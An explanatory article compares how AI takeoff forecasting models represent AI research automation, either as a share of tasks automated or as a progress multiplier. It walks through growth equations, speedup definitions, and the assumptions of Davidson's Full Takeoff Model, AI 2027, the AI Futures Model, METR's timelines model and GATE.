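# Share of tasks automated or progress multiplier: two ways to put AI research automation into takeoff models

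## What a takeoff model computes and where automation enters it

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing part of human cognitive work to far exceeding humans at it. Takeoff models are mathematical forecasts of how quickly that happens. They rest on a feedback loop in which AI systems help with the research that produces better AI systems, which then help more. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this conclusion does not follow from the premise alone, because the loop can die out if each improvement makes the next one harder to find, or if another research input, such as computing power, runs short.

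To forecast which of these happens, a modeler has to quantify how much AI contributes to AI research, both today and at each later level of capability. One option is to estimate the automated task share, written f, which is the fraction of research tasks that AI performs, and then calculate how that share affects the pace of research. The other is to estimate the pace directly as a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. The rest of the model is much the same with either number.

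### From research to capability

Takeoff models start with computing power, or "compute", which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. An AI system's capability depends on how much compute its developer uses to train it and on how good the training algorithms are. Software efficiency measures how good the algorithms are. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. On one simple measure they give, matching the text prediction of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, took 700 times less training compute in 2026 than in 2019, so software efficiency rose 700-fold, or a little over 2.5-fold a year.

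Multiplying software efficiency by training compute gives effective compute, the quantity at the center of most of these models. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a study for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, offers the example that one FLOP of training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. A training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would then count as 10^27 effective FLOP in 2020 terms. Because the two components multiply, so do their yearly growth factors. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), starts from software efficiency growing fivefold a year and compute growing 2.6-fold, which together make effective compute grow 13-fold a year. (METR is a research organization that measures what AI systems can do.)

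This is convenient, but it assumes that every algorithmic advance, even an entirely new training method, is equivalent to buying more chips. Davidson openly states the assumption that some amount of compute, possibly enormous, would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, and that better software merely lowers the amount. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody can state how much compute a new algorithm saves without first choosing a test of "equal capability", and they find the idea that one quantity of training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught". Their website now shows by default the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI capability, and their model adds a constant number of index points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. This makes the output easier to compare with published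 scores, but it doesn't establish how much any index point is worth for research.

The last link runs from effective compute to what AI can do, including how much of the research it can take over, which completes the loop. This link takes time because a better algorithm yields a better AI only after somebody trains a model with it. Davidson's model omits such delays. Lifland and colleagues left out retraining time until August 2026, when they began to simulate the leading developer's training run explicitly. This change makes very fast takeoffs less likely in their model.

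### The growth equation

Most of the models use some version of one equation for software efficiency, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation:

S′/S = R · S^(−β)

Here S is software efficiency, set to 1 at the starting date, and S′ is how much it is rising per year at a given moment, so S′/S is its proportional growth rate. R is research production, the amount of research done per year. The exponent β (beta) determines how much harder improvements become as software gets better. When β is above zero, S^(−β) shrinks as S rises, so the same research effort produces a smaller percentage improvement. Constant effort would produce constant percentage growth indefinitely if β were zero.

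Fivefold growth a year corresponds to an instantaneous growth rate of 1.61, the natural logarithm of 5, so R equals 1.61 at the start, when S is 1. If R stays at 1.61 and β is 0.5, software efficiency rises about 3.3-fold in the first year and only about 2.1-fold in the second. To keep the growth rate at 1.61, R would have to double every time S quadrupled. METR uses values of β between 0.3 and 1, so steady progress in Kwa's model always requires growing research effort. Takeoff speeds up or slows down depending on whether AI can supply that growth.

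R itself has two main ingredients: research labor, meaning the work of human researchers and of the AI systems that assist or replace them, and experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas. Kwa combines them in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. He raises each ingredient to a power and multiplies the results, so that

R = (labor)^α · (compute)^ζ

If α is 0.25, which is within his range, doubling the labor raises research production by only 19 percent, since 2^0.25 is about 1.19. The corresponding exponent for compute is ζ (zeta).

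Modelers disagree about how far labor and compute can substitute for each other. In Kwa's function, unlimited compute would produce unlimited progress even if labor stayed the same. The AI Futures Model, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and their collaborators published in December 2025, rules this out by treating the two as slight complements, meaning that each is less valuable when the other is scarce. Davidson also lets limited physical compute hold back software research, no matter how many AI researchers are working.

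*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the same growth equation but makes experiment compute the only research input, on the grounds that compute may be the primary bottleneck and that the simplification makes the mathematics easier. Because the model includes neither human nor AI labor, adding AI researchers cannot speed up progress in it. Its assumptions therefore rule out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates itself on a fixed stock of hardware. An appendix considers adding human labor.

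### Two places to put automation

The task share enters inside R, and Kwa's version is the easiest to follow. He divides AI research into tasks. AI performs a fraction f of them and the L human researchers concentrate on the rest, so each remaining task gets L/(1−f) of human labor. When AI does half the tasks, each of the others gets twice as much human labor. Kwa assumes that AI always does its tasks fast enough not to delay the researchers, so the human tasks determine how fast research goes, and L/(1−f) is the labor that goes into R.

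A rule for f completes the feedback loop. In Kwa's model, f follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off just short of 100 percent. At each step, the computer takes f from the curve, calculates R, advances S using the growth equation, and multiplies S by compute to get the effective compute that determines a new, higher f. Nobody has to specify how much faster research goes with AI than without it, because the model produces that figure as an output.

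Davidson's Full Takeoff Model has the same kind of loop on a larger scale. AI automates tasks in software research, chip design and the wider economy, so automation also makes compute cheaper and provides more money for training. *GATE* (2025), from the research organization Epoch AI, is similar. It combines a compute-based model of AI development with a model of automation and a model of economic growth that calculates investment.

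The progress multiplier enters outside R. It multiplies the growth rate that human researchers would achieve alone:

S′/S = M · (growth rate without AI help)

The best-known example is *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland set out a series of capability milestones and estimate how long people would need to get from each one to the next with no AI help, no additional hardware and no growth in the number of researchers. They also estimate a multiplier for the AI at each milestone, and their simulation changes the multiplier gradually between milestones.

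As a hypothetical example, a gap that would take human researchers six years to close takes two years at a constant multiplier of 3. If the multiplier is 3 for the first half of the work and 6 for the second, the first half takes a year and the second takes six months, for a total of a year and a half.

That calculation uses neither β nor effective compute. Davidson measures the distance between milestones in multiples of effective compute, while Kokotajlo and Lifland measure it in years of human work, which already include any tendency of ideas to get harder to find. For the first gap between milestones, they account for this tendency only implicitly, through their sense of how long the work would take. A skeptic who thinks research gets harder faster than they assume has to dispute the number of years there, rather than change an exponent and rerun the model. But their method can take account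 of evidence that a smooth curve in effective compute cannot, such as an argument that a particular research skill needs a new kind of training.

Both approaches involve judgment. Kokotajlo and Lifland say their forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", and Kwa calls his parameter values "basically educated guesses".

A value for f also implies a value for M if AI affects software progress only through R and M refers to software progress as a whole, not to a narrower activity such as coding. M is then research production with AI divided by research production without it, at the same software efficiency and with the same people and compute. In Kwa's model that ratio is (1/(1−f))^α. With α at 0.25, a task share of one half gives a progress multiplier of 1.19, and a share of nine tenths gives about 1.8.

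The AI Futures Model draws on both. It derives the share of coding tasks that AI performs from effective compute, and treats research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, as a separate ability that AI also acquires. The original version used METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, to estimate how much effective compute full automation of coding would require. Since August 2026 the model has had two other ways to estimate this. One extrapolates AI company revenue. The other, which its developers prefer, uses coding uplift, the speedup that AI gives to software engineers at AI companies, and that speedup's growth rate. This method therefore uses a measure of speed to help estimate how the share of automated tasks rises with effective compute.

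### Where takeoff starts and ends

The main result of a takeoff model is usually a duration, but the start and end events differ between models. Davidson counts the years from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes to their engineering and workflow, and could make them within a year if they prioritized them. "Automate" requires enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who now does the task, so a single demonstration does not count.

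He concedes that the starting point is fairly arbitrary. With a 5 percent threshold, one isolated success such as self-driving cars might be enough to mark the start of takeoff, and with a 50 percent threshold, AI might already have transformed the economy by then. He roughly estimates that 20 percent corresponds to AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion, half of which goes to human labor. He also reports the interval for software and hardware research alone, so the model gives two takeoff durations.

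Kokotajlo and Lifland measure takeoff from a milestone inside an AI company, the Superhuman Coder (SC). This is AI that does the coding in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer, and that the company can run in 30 times as many copies as it has researchers, using 5 percent of its compute. Their last milestone is artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that exceeds the best human professional at every cognitive task by twice the margin between the best professional and the median one. This is well beyond Davidson's endpoint, which only requires AI to match human professionals and run in sufficient numbers.

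The AI Futures Model also ends at superintelligence but starts from the Automated Coder (AC). Lifland and colleagues define this as AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They describe the older SC milestone as somewhat stronger. The definition of the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has changed since 2025, when it required AI to do the best human researcher's job 30 times faster and in 30 times as many copies. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places SAR roughly where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

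The same sequence of events can give different takeoff lengths under different definitions. In a hypothetical future, AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks in 2028, AC arrives in 2030, SC arrives in 2031, AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks in 2033, and ASI arrives in 2034. Takeoff then lasts five years under Davidson's definition, four under the AI Futures Model's and three under *AI 2027*'s.

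The *AI 2027* figures also assume no growth in training compute after SC, whereas the other models let compute grow. Kwa does not claim to forecast takeoff, because his model does not treat research taste separately. He presents it as a forecast of when AI research becomes almost fully automated, not of how fast AI improves after that.

| Model | Author and date | How automation enters | Start and end |
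|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Davidson, June 2023 | Task share, from effective compute | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, to 100% |
| GATE | Epoch AI, March 2025 | Task automation, from a compute-based model of AI development | The economy's transition to advanced AI, without a single headline interval |
| *AI 2027* takeoff forecast | Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Progress multiplier at each milestone | SC to ASI |
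| AI Futures Model | AI Futures Project, December 2025, revised August 2026 | Share of coding tasks, from effective compute, plus research taste | AC to ASI |
| Simpler timelines model | Kwa, METR, February 2026 | Task share, from effective compute | Present day to 99% automation of AI research and development |

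## Deciding what a multiplier multiplies

The progress multiplier M applies only to software progress, meaning growth in software efficiency. Most published estimates of how much AI speeds up research refer to something else, such as how much code programmers write or how much work researchers get done. Those figures can be several times larger than M for the same AI at the same company, so anyone using one in a takeoff model has to find out what it refers to and convert it.

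### Five quantities that people call a speedup

Coding speed is the easiest to observe, but even that can mean either the speedup per hour of coding or the increase in total code. Kwa separates the two in a 2026 note on code output at the AI company Anthropic. They differ because researchers change how much time they spend coding when it gets faster. A researcher who codes ten times faster but spends half as long coding produces five times as much code.

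Kwa then estimates how much the extra code increases research output. He treats a researcher's output as a Cobb-Douglas function of code and everything else the researcher does, such as thinking, running experiments and communicating. Under this assumption, if AI multiplies the amount of code by some factor, it multiplies research output by that factor raised to the power of the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If they spent half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, nine times as much code makes each researcher three times as productive.

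That is a speedup in research labor, which can be serial or parallel. Ryan Greenblatt defines both in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. (Redwood Research is an AI safety organization, and Mythos is one of Anthropic's models.) The serial speedup from AI is the X at which a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI assistance and giving it up to have all its employees work X times faster at everything, including meetings. The parallel speedup is the X at which the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI assistance and giving it up to become X times as large, with new employees who have the same mix of skills and the same knowledge of the company as the existing ones.

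A parallel speedup is worth much less than a serial speedup of the same size because some steps have to wait for others. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of improving a robot factory. Engineers have to identify a possible improvement, implement it and test it, probably several times. Hiring more engineers doesn't eliminate the time these steps take.

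Greenblatt also distinguishes labor speedups from two measures that are easier to collect. One is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. This can overstate the benefit, because people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. The other is the fraction of work that AI does. He warns that, depending on how one counts, AI that does 90 percent of the work can be far less useful than a tenfold serial speedup. In Kwa's task model, one reason is that when AI does 90 percent of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as many people, which is a parallel gain.

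Software progress depends on compute as well as labor, so it speeds up less than labor does. A company's R&D pace is vaguer. Some writers mean software progress alone, while others also include product development, infrastructure or the gains from larger training runs.

Overall capability growth is growth in effective compute, so it also includes the gains from larger training runs. METR (2025) measures this growth between two models by how much more compute a team would have needed to match the newer model if it had used the older model's algorithms and had about three months to adapt them.

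For software and overall progress, a speedup multiplies the growth rate, not the yearly growth factor. Suppose software efficiency grows fivefold a year without AI help and ideas get no harder to find. With a multiplier of 2, two years of progress happen in one, so efficiency grows 25-fold a year rather than tenfold.

### The definition in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and Lifland define their AI R&D progress multiplier by comparing how fast the leading AI company would make algorithmic progress with and without post-2024 AI. If the company would need N weeks without that AI to make the progress it makes in one week with it, the multiplier is N.

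Neither version is allowed to scale up its compute significantly. An appendix suggests limiting both additional computing capacity and any increase in the largest training run to about 1 percent. Researchers can then try out improved algorithms but can't make progress simply by training bigger models. So the multiplier covers only software progress, despite its name. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) renames it "AI software R&D uplift".

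The company without AI help still has to use AI, since AI is what it studies. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore allow AI a "static role". Researchers may run experiments on AI models, use them to generate synthetic training data, or distill a large model by training a smaller one to imitate it. They may not use AI to improve the training process itself, or to think up, prioritize or implement experiments. These rules are meant to count only AI help with the kinds of work that human researchers do now.

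Both versions also have the same human workforce, which is the one that OpenBrain, the fictional leading company in *AI 2027*, would have if past growth in staff continued and nobody automated research. Compute follows a similar projection. Kokotajlo and Lifland apply this baseline to every company and change only its AI.

They chose it because a comparison with actual staff gives strange results once AI does most of the work. Suppose AI does all of a company's research, five times as fast as its 1,000 researchers could without AI, and the company then dismisses 750 of them. Progress continues at the same pace. But if the remaining 250 would make progress two-thirds as fast as the original 1,000 without AI, the multiplier relative to actual staff rises from 5 to 7.5, although the AI is no better. A sudden increase in compute would also raise this multiplier, because AI workers can use large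 amounts of compute better than humans can.

For this reason, Kokotajlo and Lifland warn against reading their multiplier as a multiple of the company's current human labor. They call the projected workforce the "least bad solution" they have found, and acknowledge that it makes the multiplier less relevant to any particular company. It also makes the multiplier harder to measure, because employees who estimate how much AI speeds up their company will probably compare the present with the same colleagues working without AI, not with the projected workforce. The two baselines should differ little while AI has little effect on hiring, but the difference could become large later.

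The baseline year matters too. If AI in 2024 already made software progress 1.1 times as fast as it would have been without AI, a multiplier of 2 relative to 2024 is a multiplier of 2.2 relative to no AI.

The multiplier accounts for compute shortages, but not for research getting harder as people use up the easier ideas. It therefore describes how much AI speeds up research from a given state of the art. The AI Futures Project found that the separate timelines model behind *AI 2027* had mistakenly omitted this growing difficulty, so in that model a lasting twofold uplift doubled the growth of software efficiency forever.

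The earlier example with β at 0.5 shows the size of the error. Without AI, the growth rate of software efficiency falls from 1.61 to 0.89 over the first year. If AI doubles research production throughout, the growth rate starts at 3.22 and falls to 1.23 by the end of the year. It is then 1.4 times the rate without AI, because the company with AI has already made more of the easy improvements. According to the AI Futures Project, correcting this mistake and lowering its estimates of early uplift delayed the predicted arrival of the Superhuman Coder by about two years in a run with median parameter values. The old timelines model had also treated labor as the only input to software progress, and adding experiment compute delayed the arrival by about another year.

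### From more researchers to faster progress

Converting parallel labor into overall progress takes three steps, and the numbers in each are rough. The first step converts parallel labor into serial labor. The AI Futures Model does this with an exponent of 0.5, a square root, so nine times as many researchers are equivalent to the original number working three times as fast.

An exponent implies that extra researchers always help a little. Epoch AI instead proposes a ceiling, set by the tools that let people divide up work and do it in parallel. Beyond the ceiling, more researchers would add nothing until the tools improved. The two approaches could give similar results for a modest increase in staff but very different results for the millions of AI workers a company might eventually run.

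The second step uses Greenblatt's formula:

R&D speed = (serial labor)^0.55 · (experiment compute)^0.45

Each quantity is a multiple of its starting value. Greenblatt has the exponents add up to 1 because he reasons that a company with researchers X times as fast and X times as much experiment compute would make progress X times as fast. He says the formula covers "just AI R&D progress (like algorithmic progress)" and ignores diminishing returns over time. His R&D speed is therefore the same kind of quantity as M, although he compares it with no AI, or the AI of 2020, and doesn't use a projected workforce.

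To find M, one leaves compute at 1, because the company has the same compute with AI help and without it. Tripling serial labor then gives an M of 3^0.55, or about 1.8. Growing compute can make research faster than it is today without raising M. In one of Kwa's examples, compute grows eightfold over two years while AI's serial speedup reaches 3.52. Research is then 5.1 times as fast as at the start, but AI help accounts for only a factor of 2.

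The exponents are largely a matter of judgment. Greenblatt also considers 0.7 for labor and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, as well as the reverse. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that frontier researchers with a tenth of their compute would progress 40 percent as fast, which implies about 0.6 for labor and 0.4 for compute if the two add up to 1. They reached that guess by lowering the median answer of 60 percent from an informal poll of a few AI safety researchers, because they thought frontier work needs more compute. The poll's 60 percent would imply nearly 0.8 for labor.

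Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes an alternative in which labor and compute are complements, and the speed of progress has a maximum for any fixed amount of compute. With equal weights on the two inputs and the complementarity used in the paper's illustration, tripling labor speeds up progress 1.68-fold, compared with 1.73-fold under an equally weighted Cobb-Douglas function. Increasing labor thirtyfold speeds up progress 4.1-fold instead of 5.5-fold, and no increase in labor speeds it up more than 32-fold.

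Existing data do not settle which function is right. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fits two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labor and compute are substitutes in the baseline model but complements in the one that accounts for the growing size of leading AI models. The disagreement matters little for a threefold speedup, but it makes any conversion of very large labor gains unreliable.

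The last step goes from software progress to overall progress. If software accounts for a share s of overall progress and AI help does not affect the growth of training compute, then

overall speedup = s · M + (1 − s)

Kokotajlo and Lifland put s at about one half, so an M of 1.8 gives an overall speedup of 1.4. Greenblatt puts s at about two-thirds, which gives an overall speedup of nearly 1.6. In Kwa's timelines model, software grows fivefold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, which implies an s of 63 percent.

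The table starts from three different levels and fills in the others, using exponents of 0.5 and 0.55, constant compute and s = 0.5.

| Quantity | Start from 9x parallel labor | Start from 2x software progress | Start from 2x overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel research labor | 9 | 12 | 54 |
| Serial research labor | 3 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Software progress (M) | 1.8 | 2 | 3 |
| Overall capability growth | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2 |

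Working backwards from a progress multiplier to the labor speedup it requires magnifies the uncertainty. With Greenblatt's alternative exponents, the serial speedup needed to double software progress ranges from 2.7 times, if labor's exponent is 0.7, to 10 times, if it is 0.3. Achieving the same effect by adding researchers would take from 7 to about 100 times as many.

Together, the first two steps raise parallel labor to the power of 0.275. This is close to the 0.25 used earlier for α in Kwa's timelines model, where labor is also parallel. The agreement only weakly supports the chain, since Kwa's values are guesses too.

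### What happens without the conversion

Suppose again that human researchers would take six years to close a gap between milestones, and that an AI workforce is equivalent to having 12 times as many researchers. The correct multiplier is about 2, so closing the gap takes three years. A modeler who used the serial speedup of 3.5 instead would predict 21 months, and one who used the parallel figure of 12 would predict six months.

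Mistakes can also occur when converting between software progress and overall progress. In one of their estimates, Kokotajlo and Lifland start from a survey answer of about 5 for the speedup in overall progress and double it to get the speedup in software. They say this works for high multipliers, and the formula above gives 9, close to their 10. At low multipliers, doubling gives far too high a figure. It would turn an overall speedup of 1.4 into a software speedup of 2.8, when the correct figure is 1.8.

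Kwa applied a multiplier on software progress to Anthropic's threshold for concern about automated research, which refers to overall progress. In April 2026, Anthropic stated that AI had fallen well short of doubling "the overall pace of our AI progress". Using Greenblatt's exponents, Kwa calculated that a serial speedup of 3.52 would double R&D speed, and concluded that the threshold would not be triggered until researchers reached a speedup of about 3.5. But those exponents give the speed of software progress. With software at two-thirds of the total, doubling software progress speeds up overall progress by a factor of only 1.67.

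Greenblatt estimates that doubling overall progress requires a serial speedup of about 5.3, and he understands the AI Futures Model to imply about 8. Kwa's figure is right if Anthropic's threshold refers to software progress alone. If the threshold also includes gains from larger training runs, as its wording suggests, Kwa's calculation makes it look closer than it is.

Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require an uplift about ten times the one it observed, or about 40 if one uses the fourfold productivity gain its employees reported. Greenblatt objects that a fortyfold serial speedup would far more than double overall progress. If the employees' answers were closer to parallel speedups, however, 40 would correspond to a serial speedup of 6.3, and Greenblatt's constants would give an overall speedup of about 2.2. That would largely reconcile the two estimates, but the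 parallel reading is only a guess about what the employees had in mind.

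## Forecasting the share of tasks automated from computing power

A modeler who starts from the task share has to forecast it for AI systems that don't exist yet. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model does this with a curve that links the effective compute of the largest training run to the share of tasks the resulting AI could perform. The modeler sets most of the curve by estimating how much effective compute it would take to train AI that can perform every cognitive task, and how much less it would take for AI that can perform 20 percent of them. The rest of the model calculates how quickly developers move along the curve.

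### Which tasks count

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of someone's work that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. This covers nearly all office work and the mental part of manual jobs, such as a plumber making sense of what is behind a wall.

Davidson weights tasks by their value in 2020, so AI that took over bookkeeping would add 3 percentage points to the share if bookkeeping made up 3 percent of the value of cognitive work that year. A task tends to take up less of the economy once automation has made it cheap, so with current weights the share could fall just because automation had succeeded. Fixed weights avoid this problem, but a list of tasks from 2020 leaves out any work that people invent later. Davidson also concedes that the share will be hard to measure in practice.

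The model separates research tasks from those in the rest of the economy and assumes that AI needs somewhat less effective compute to automate them. When AI can readily automate 20 percent of tasks in the wider economy, it might already be able to do 40 percent of research tasks. The value of f for AI research should therefore come from the model's research share, because the economy-wide figure would understate how much AI is already helping.

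### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson's median estimate is that training AI to perform every cognitive task would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is about 300 billion times the 3×10^24 FLOP used in a training run already completed when he wrote. He builds on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, known as Bio Anchors, which estimated training requirements from comparisons with the human brain and evolution.

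He then asks how much less computing power would be enough for AI that can readily perform 20 percent of tasks. The ratio between the two requirements is the effective FLOP gap. His best guess is 10,000, which puts the 20 percent point at 10^32 FLOP. He considers anything from 10 to 100 million plausible.

This guess rests on several kinds of weak evidence. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might be enough to go from automating 20 percent of tasks to automating all of them, which would take about 100,000 times as much compute. On some language benchmarks, extrapolated scores reach the top with about 10,000 times less compute than on others, and he expects real jobs to vary more than benchmarks do.

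Comparisons between brains suggest a much smaller gap. People with brains 10 percent larger score about five IQ points higher on average. He extrapolates from this, "heroically" in his words, that a tenfold larger brain would add about 120 points. If a tenfold larger AI model needs 100 times the training compute, the gap is only two factors of ten. But this argument treats intelligence as a single scale. AI can be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so it could automate a fifth of all work long before it could do the rest.

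If AI could learn the easier tasks from examples that take seconds but needed examples that take months for the hardest ones, the gap would exceed a factor of 100,000. But companies may find it so awkward to automate part of a job that AI has to be nearly good enough for the whole job before it is useful, which would make the gap smaller.

None of this measures how compute translates into the ability to do paid work. The figure of 10,000 is a compromise between arguments whose estimates differ by a factor of 1,000 or more. In Davidson's sensitivity analysis, only the requirement for full automation affects takeoff speed more than it does.

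### From two points to a curve

Suppose AI can perform 20 percent of tasks at 10^32 FLOP of effective compute and all of them at 10^36, with the remaining tasks spread evenly over the four factors of ten in between. Each tenfold increase in effective compute then adds 20 percentage points, so AI can perform 40 percent of tasks at 10^33 FLOP, 60 percent at 10^34 and 80 percent at 10^35.

The time it takes to go from 20 to 100 percent of tasks automated depends on how fast effective compute grows. If compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, or a little over threefold, it takes eight years. If compute grows tenfold a year, it takes four. Both figures assume a constant growth rate, so they leave out any acceleration from AI's own research.

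The Full Takeoff Model spreads tasks slightly unevenly. Its code sets the requirements for several shares of tasks as multiples of the gap and draws straight lines between them on a logarithmic scale. With the best-guess gap, the two curves compare as follows.

| Share of tasks AI can perform | FLOP needed, even spread | FLOP needed, Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10^31.3 | 10^30.6 |
| 10% | 10^31.5 | 10^31.1 |
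| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 50% | 10^33.5 | 10^33.7 |
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^36 |

Above 20 percent, the difference is small. The model's share rises by about 17 points for each tenfold increase in computing power until it reaches 50 percent, and by about 22 points after that. Below 20 percent, the model has a longer tail, so AI starts to automate tasks earlier.

The main criticism of the effective FLOP gap concerns that tail, because the same parameter sets the distances on both sides of the 20 percent point. Suppose a modeler concludes that the last tasks are 1,000 times harder than previously thought, so that full automation takes 10^39 FLOP, but keeps the estimate of 10^32 for 20 percent. The gap is now 10^7. In the model, this also cuts the compute needed to automate 6 percent of tasks to about a tenth. Investment in the model speeds up when AI reaches 6 percent, so the surge comes about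 two and a half years sooner, although the modeler has learned nothing about easy tasks. If the requirements below 20 percent stay where they were, takeoff in this example lasts about 11 years instead of 8.6.

The best reply is that the difficulty of easy and hard tasks may well be related. If tasks lie close together above 20 percent, they probably lie close together below it too, and likewise if they lie far apart. This argument is reasonable when the new evidence is about how quickly AI improves with compute in general, but much less convincing when it is about one obstacle that affects only the hardest tasks, such as a need for training on projects that last months. A modeler with that kind of evidence should set the lower part of the curve separately.

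### What the model calculates and what it assumes

The curve gives the tasks AI can perform. The model also checks whether there is enough compute to automate them, but this check seldom matters. With Davidson's best-guess values, the world could run about 10 trillion copies of human-level AI by the time anyone had trained it.

Abundant compute can also improve AI's performance directly, since AI often does better when it can work on a problem for longer or make many attempts and choose the best. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a math problem and selecting one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson estimates that this effect could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Including it in his best-guess scenario brings full automation forward by about five years.

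The model does not calculate what it costs a company to reorganize its work. Instead, the word "readily" excludes by assumption any task for which the changes would be slow or unprofitable. The model therefore forecasts what AI could take over, and actual adoption could come later. Davidson expects long delays in much of the economy but shorter ones in AI research and chip production, where there are fewer regulations and no customers to win over. The assumption is therefore less of a problem for forecasting research automation than for forecasting unemployment.

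Davidson assumes that investment grows faster once AI can readily automate 6 percent of tasks in the economy, because governments and investors then "wake up" to its potential. The growth rate of human labor and equipment in hardware research rises from about 4 percent a year to 17 percent, and that of human labor in software research rises from about 20 percent to 25 percent. World spending on AI chips doubles about every three years, and the fraction of those chips used by the largest training run rises quickly to a cap. The share of the world's compute that runs AI software researchers also rises to a cap, of about 20 percent.

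Davidson chose these rates by looking at precedents such as semiconductor revenue, wartime munitions production, and American defense and space research after the Second World War, and he describes the investment assumptions as "hacky". The model calculates the timing of the wake-up from the automation curve, but it doesn't simulate anyone deciding whether a larger training run is worth the money. Faster economic growth increases spending on chips and training, but the rest of the schedule is fixed in advance.

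### The 2023 forecast and newer inputs

Davidson starts with a hand calculation that leaves out AI's contribution. Effective compute in the largest training run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by about 0.4 once the run can no longer take a larger fraction of the world's chips. At an average of 0.5 a year, crossing the gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years.

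The full model includes more obstacles to investment, which lengthen this to about 12 years. Letting AI automate research and production shortens it to about five years. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and the median time from 20 to 100 percent was 2.9 years. Among the simulations that reached full automation by 2100, a tenth took less than 0.8 years and a tenth took more than 12.5.

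The median is below five years partly because Davidson rejected combinations of inputs which implied that AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of research. This removed many cases with a wide gap and a low requirement for full automation, and lowered the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. The simulations also allow for the possibility that research is much easier to automate than other work, in which case AI research is already moving quickly when 20 percent of the economy is automated.

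For research tasks alone, the median time from 20 to 100 percent automation is 4.3 years. It is longer because the count starts earlier, when AI contributes less.

If the requirement for full automation stays at 10^36 FLOP and nothing else in the model changes, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but also makes it end sooner, because AI starts helping with research earlier. In reality, the cause of a slow takeoff might also delay full automation. For example, if the later tasks are hard to automate because AI fits badly into human organizations, AI may also be less useful in partly automated research.

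These figures date from June 2023, and at least one important input now looks far too low. Davidson assumed that, before the wake-up, software efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, or grew by about a third each year. He called this conservative because most measurements in particular fields showed it doubling every one to two years. In Kwa's model, software efficiency grows fivefold a year, and effective compute grows 13-fold, or 1.1 factors of ten.

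At that rate, a 10,000-fold gap takes 3.6 years to cross without further acceleration, compared with eight years in Davidson's hand calculation. In his simulations, automation shortened the crossing by a factor of about 2.5. The same factor would cut the 3.6 years to less than a year and a half. This is a rough calculation, not a new run of the model. The factor of 2.5 comes from runs with slower growth, and spending on compute may be unable to rise as fast by the time AI can do 20 percent of tasks. Davidson also guessed the size of the gap when estimates of software progress were lower, so a modeler who updates the rate should also reconsider the size of the gap.

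The amount of computation required for full automation matters just as much. Davidson reran his simulations with the median requirement lowered from 10^36 FLOP to about 10^31, a figure some of his readers would have found more plausible. The median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033.

### How *GATE* models investment

Epoch AI's *GATE* uses the same kind of curve. By default, AI can perform 10 percent of tasks at the start of 2025, when the largest training run is 5×10^25 effective FLOP, and all of them once that run reaches 10^36.5. The share stays at 10 percent until effective compute reaches about a millionth of the amount needed for full automation, then rises by about 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

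The Full Takeoff Model uses a schedule for investment, whereas *GATE* has an imaginary planner who runs the world economy to make people as well off as possible over time. At every moment the planner decides how much output to consume, how much to spend on chips, hardware research, software research and other capital, and how to divide compute between training new AI and running existing AI. The planner automates a task when the benefit exceeds the cost. By default, replacing a worker takes a billion times more compute for the hardest tasks than for the easiest.

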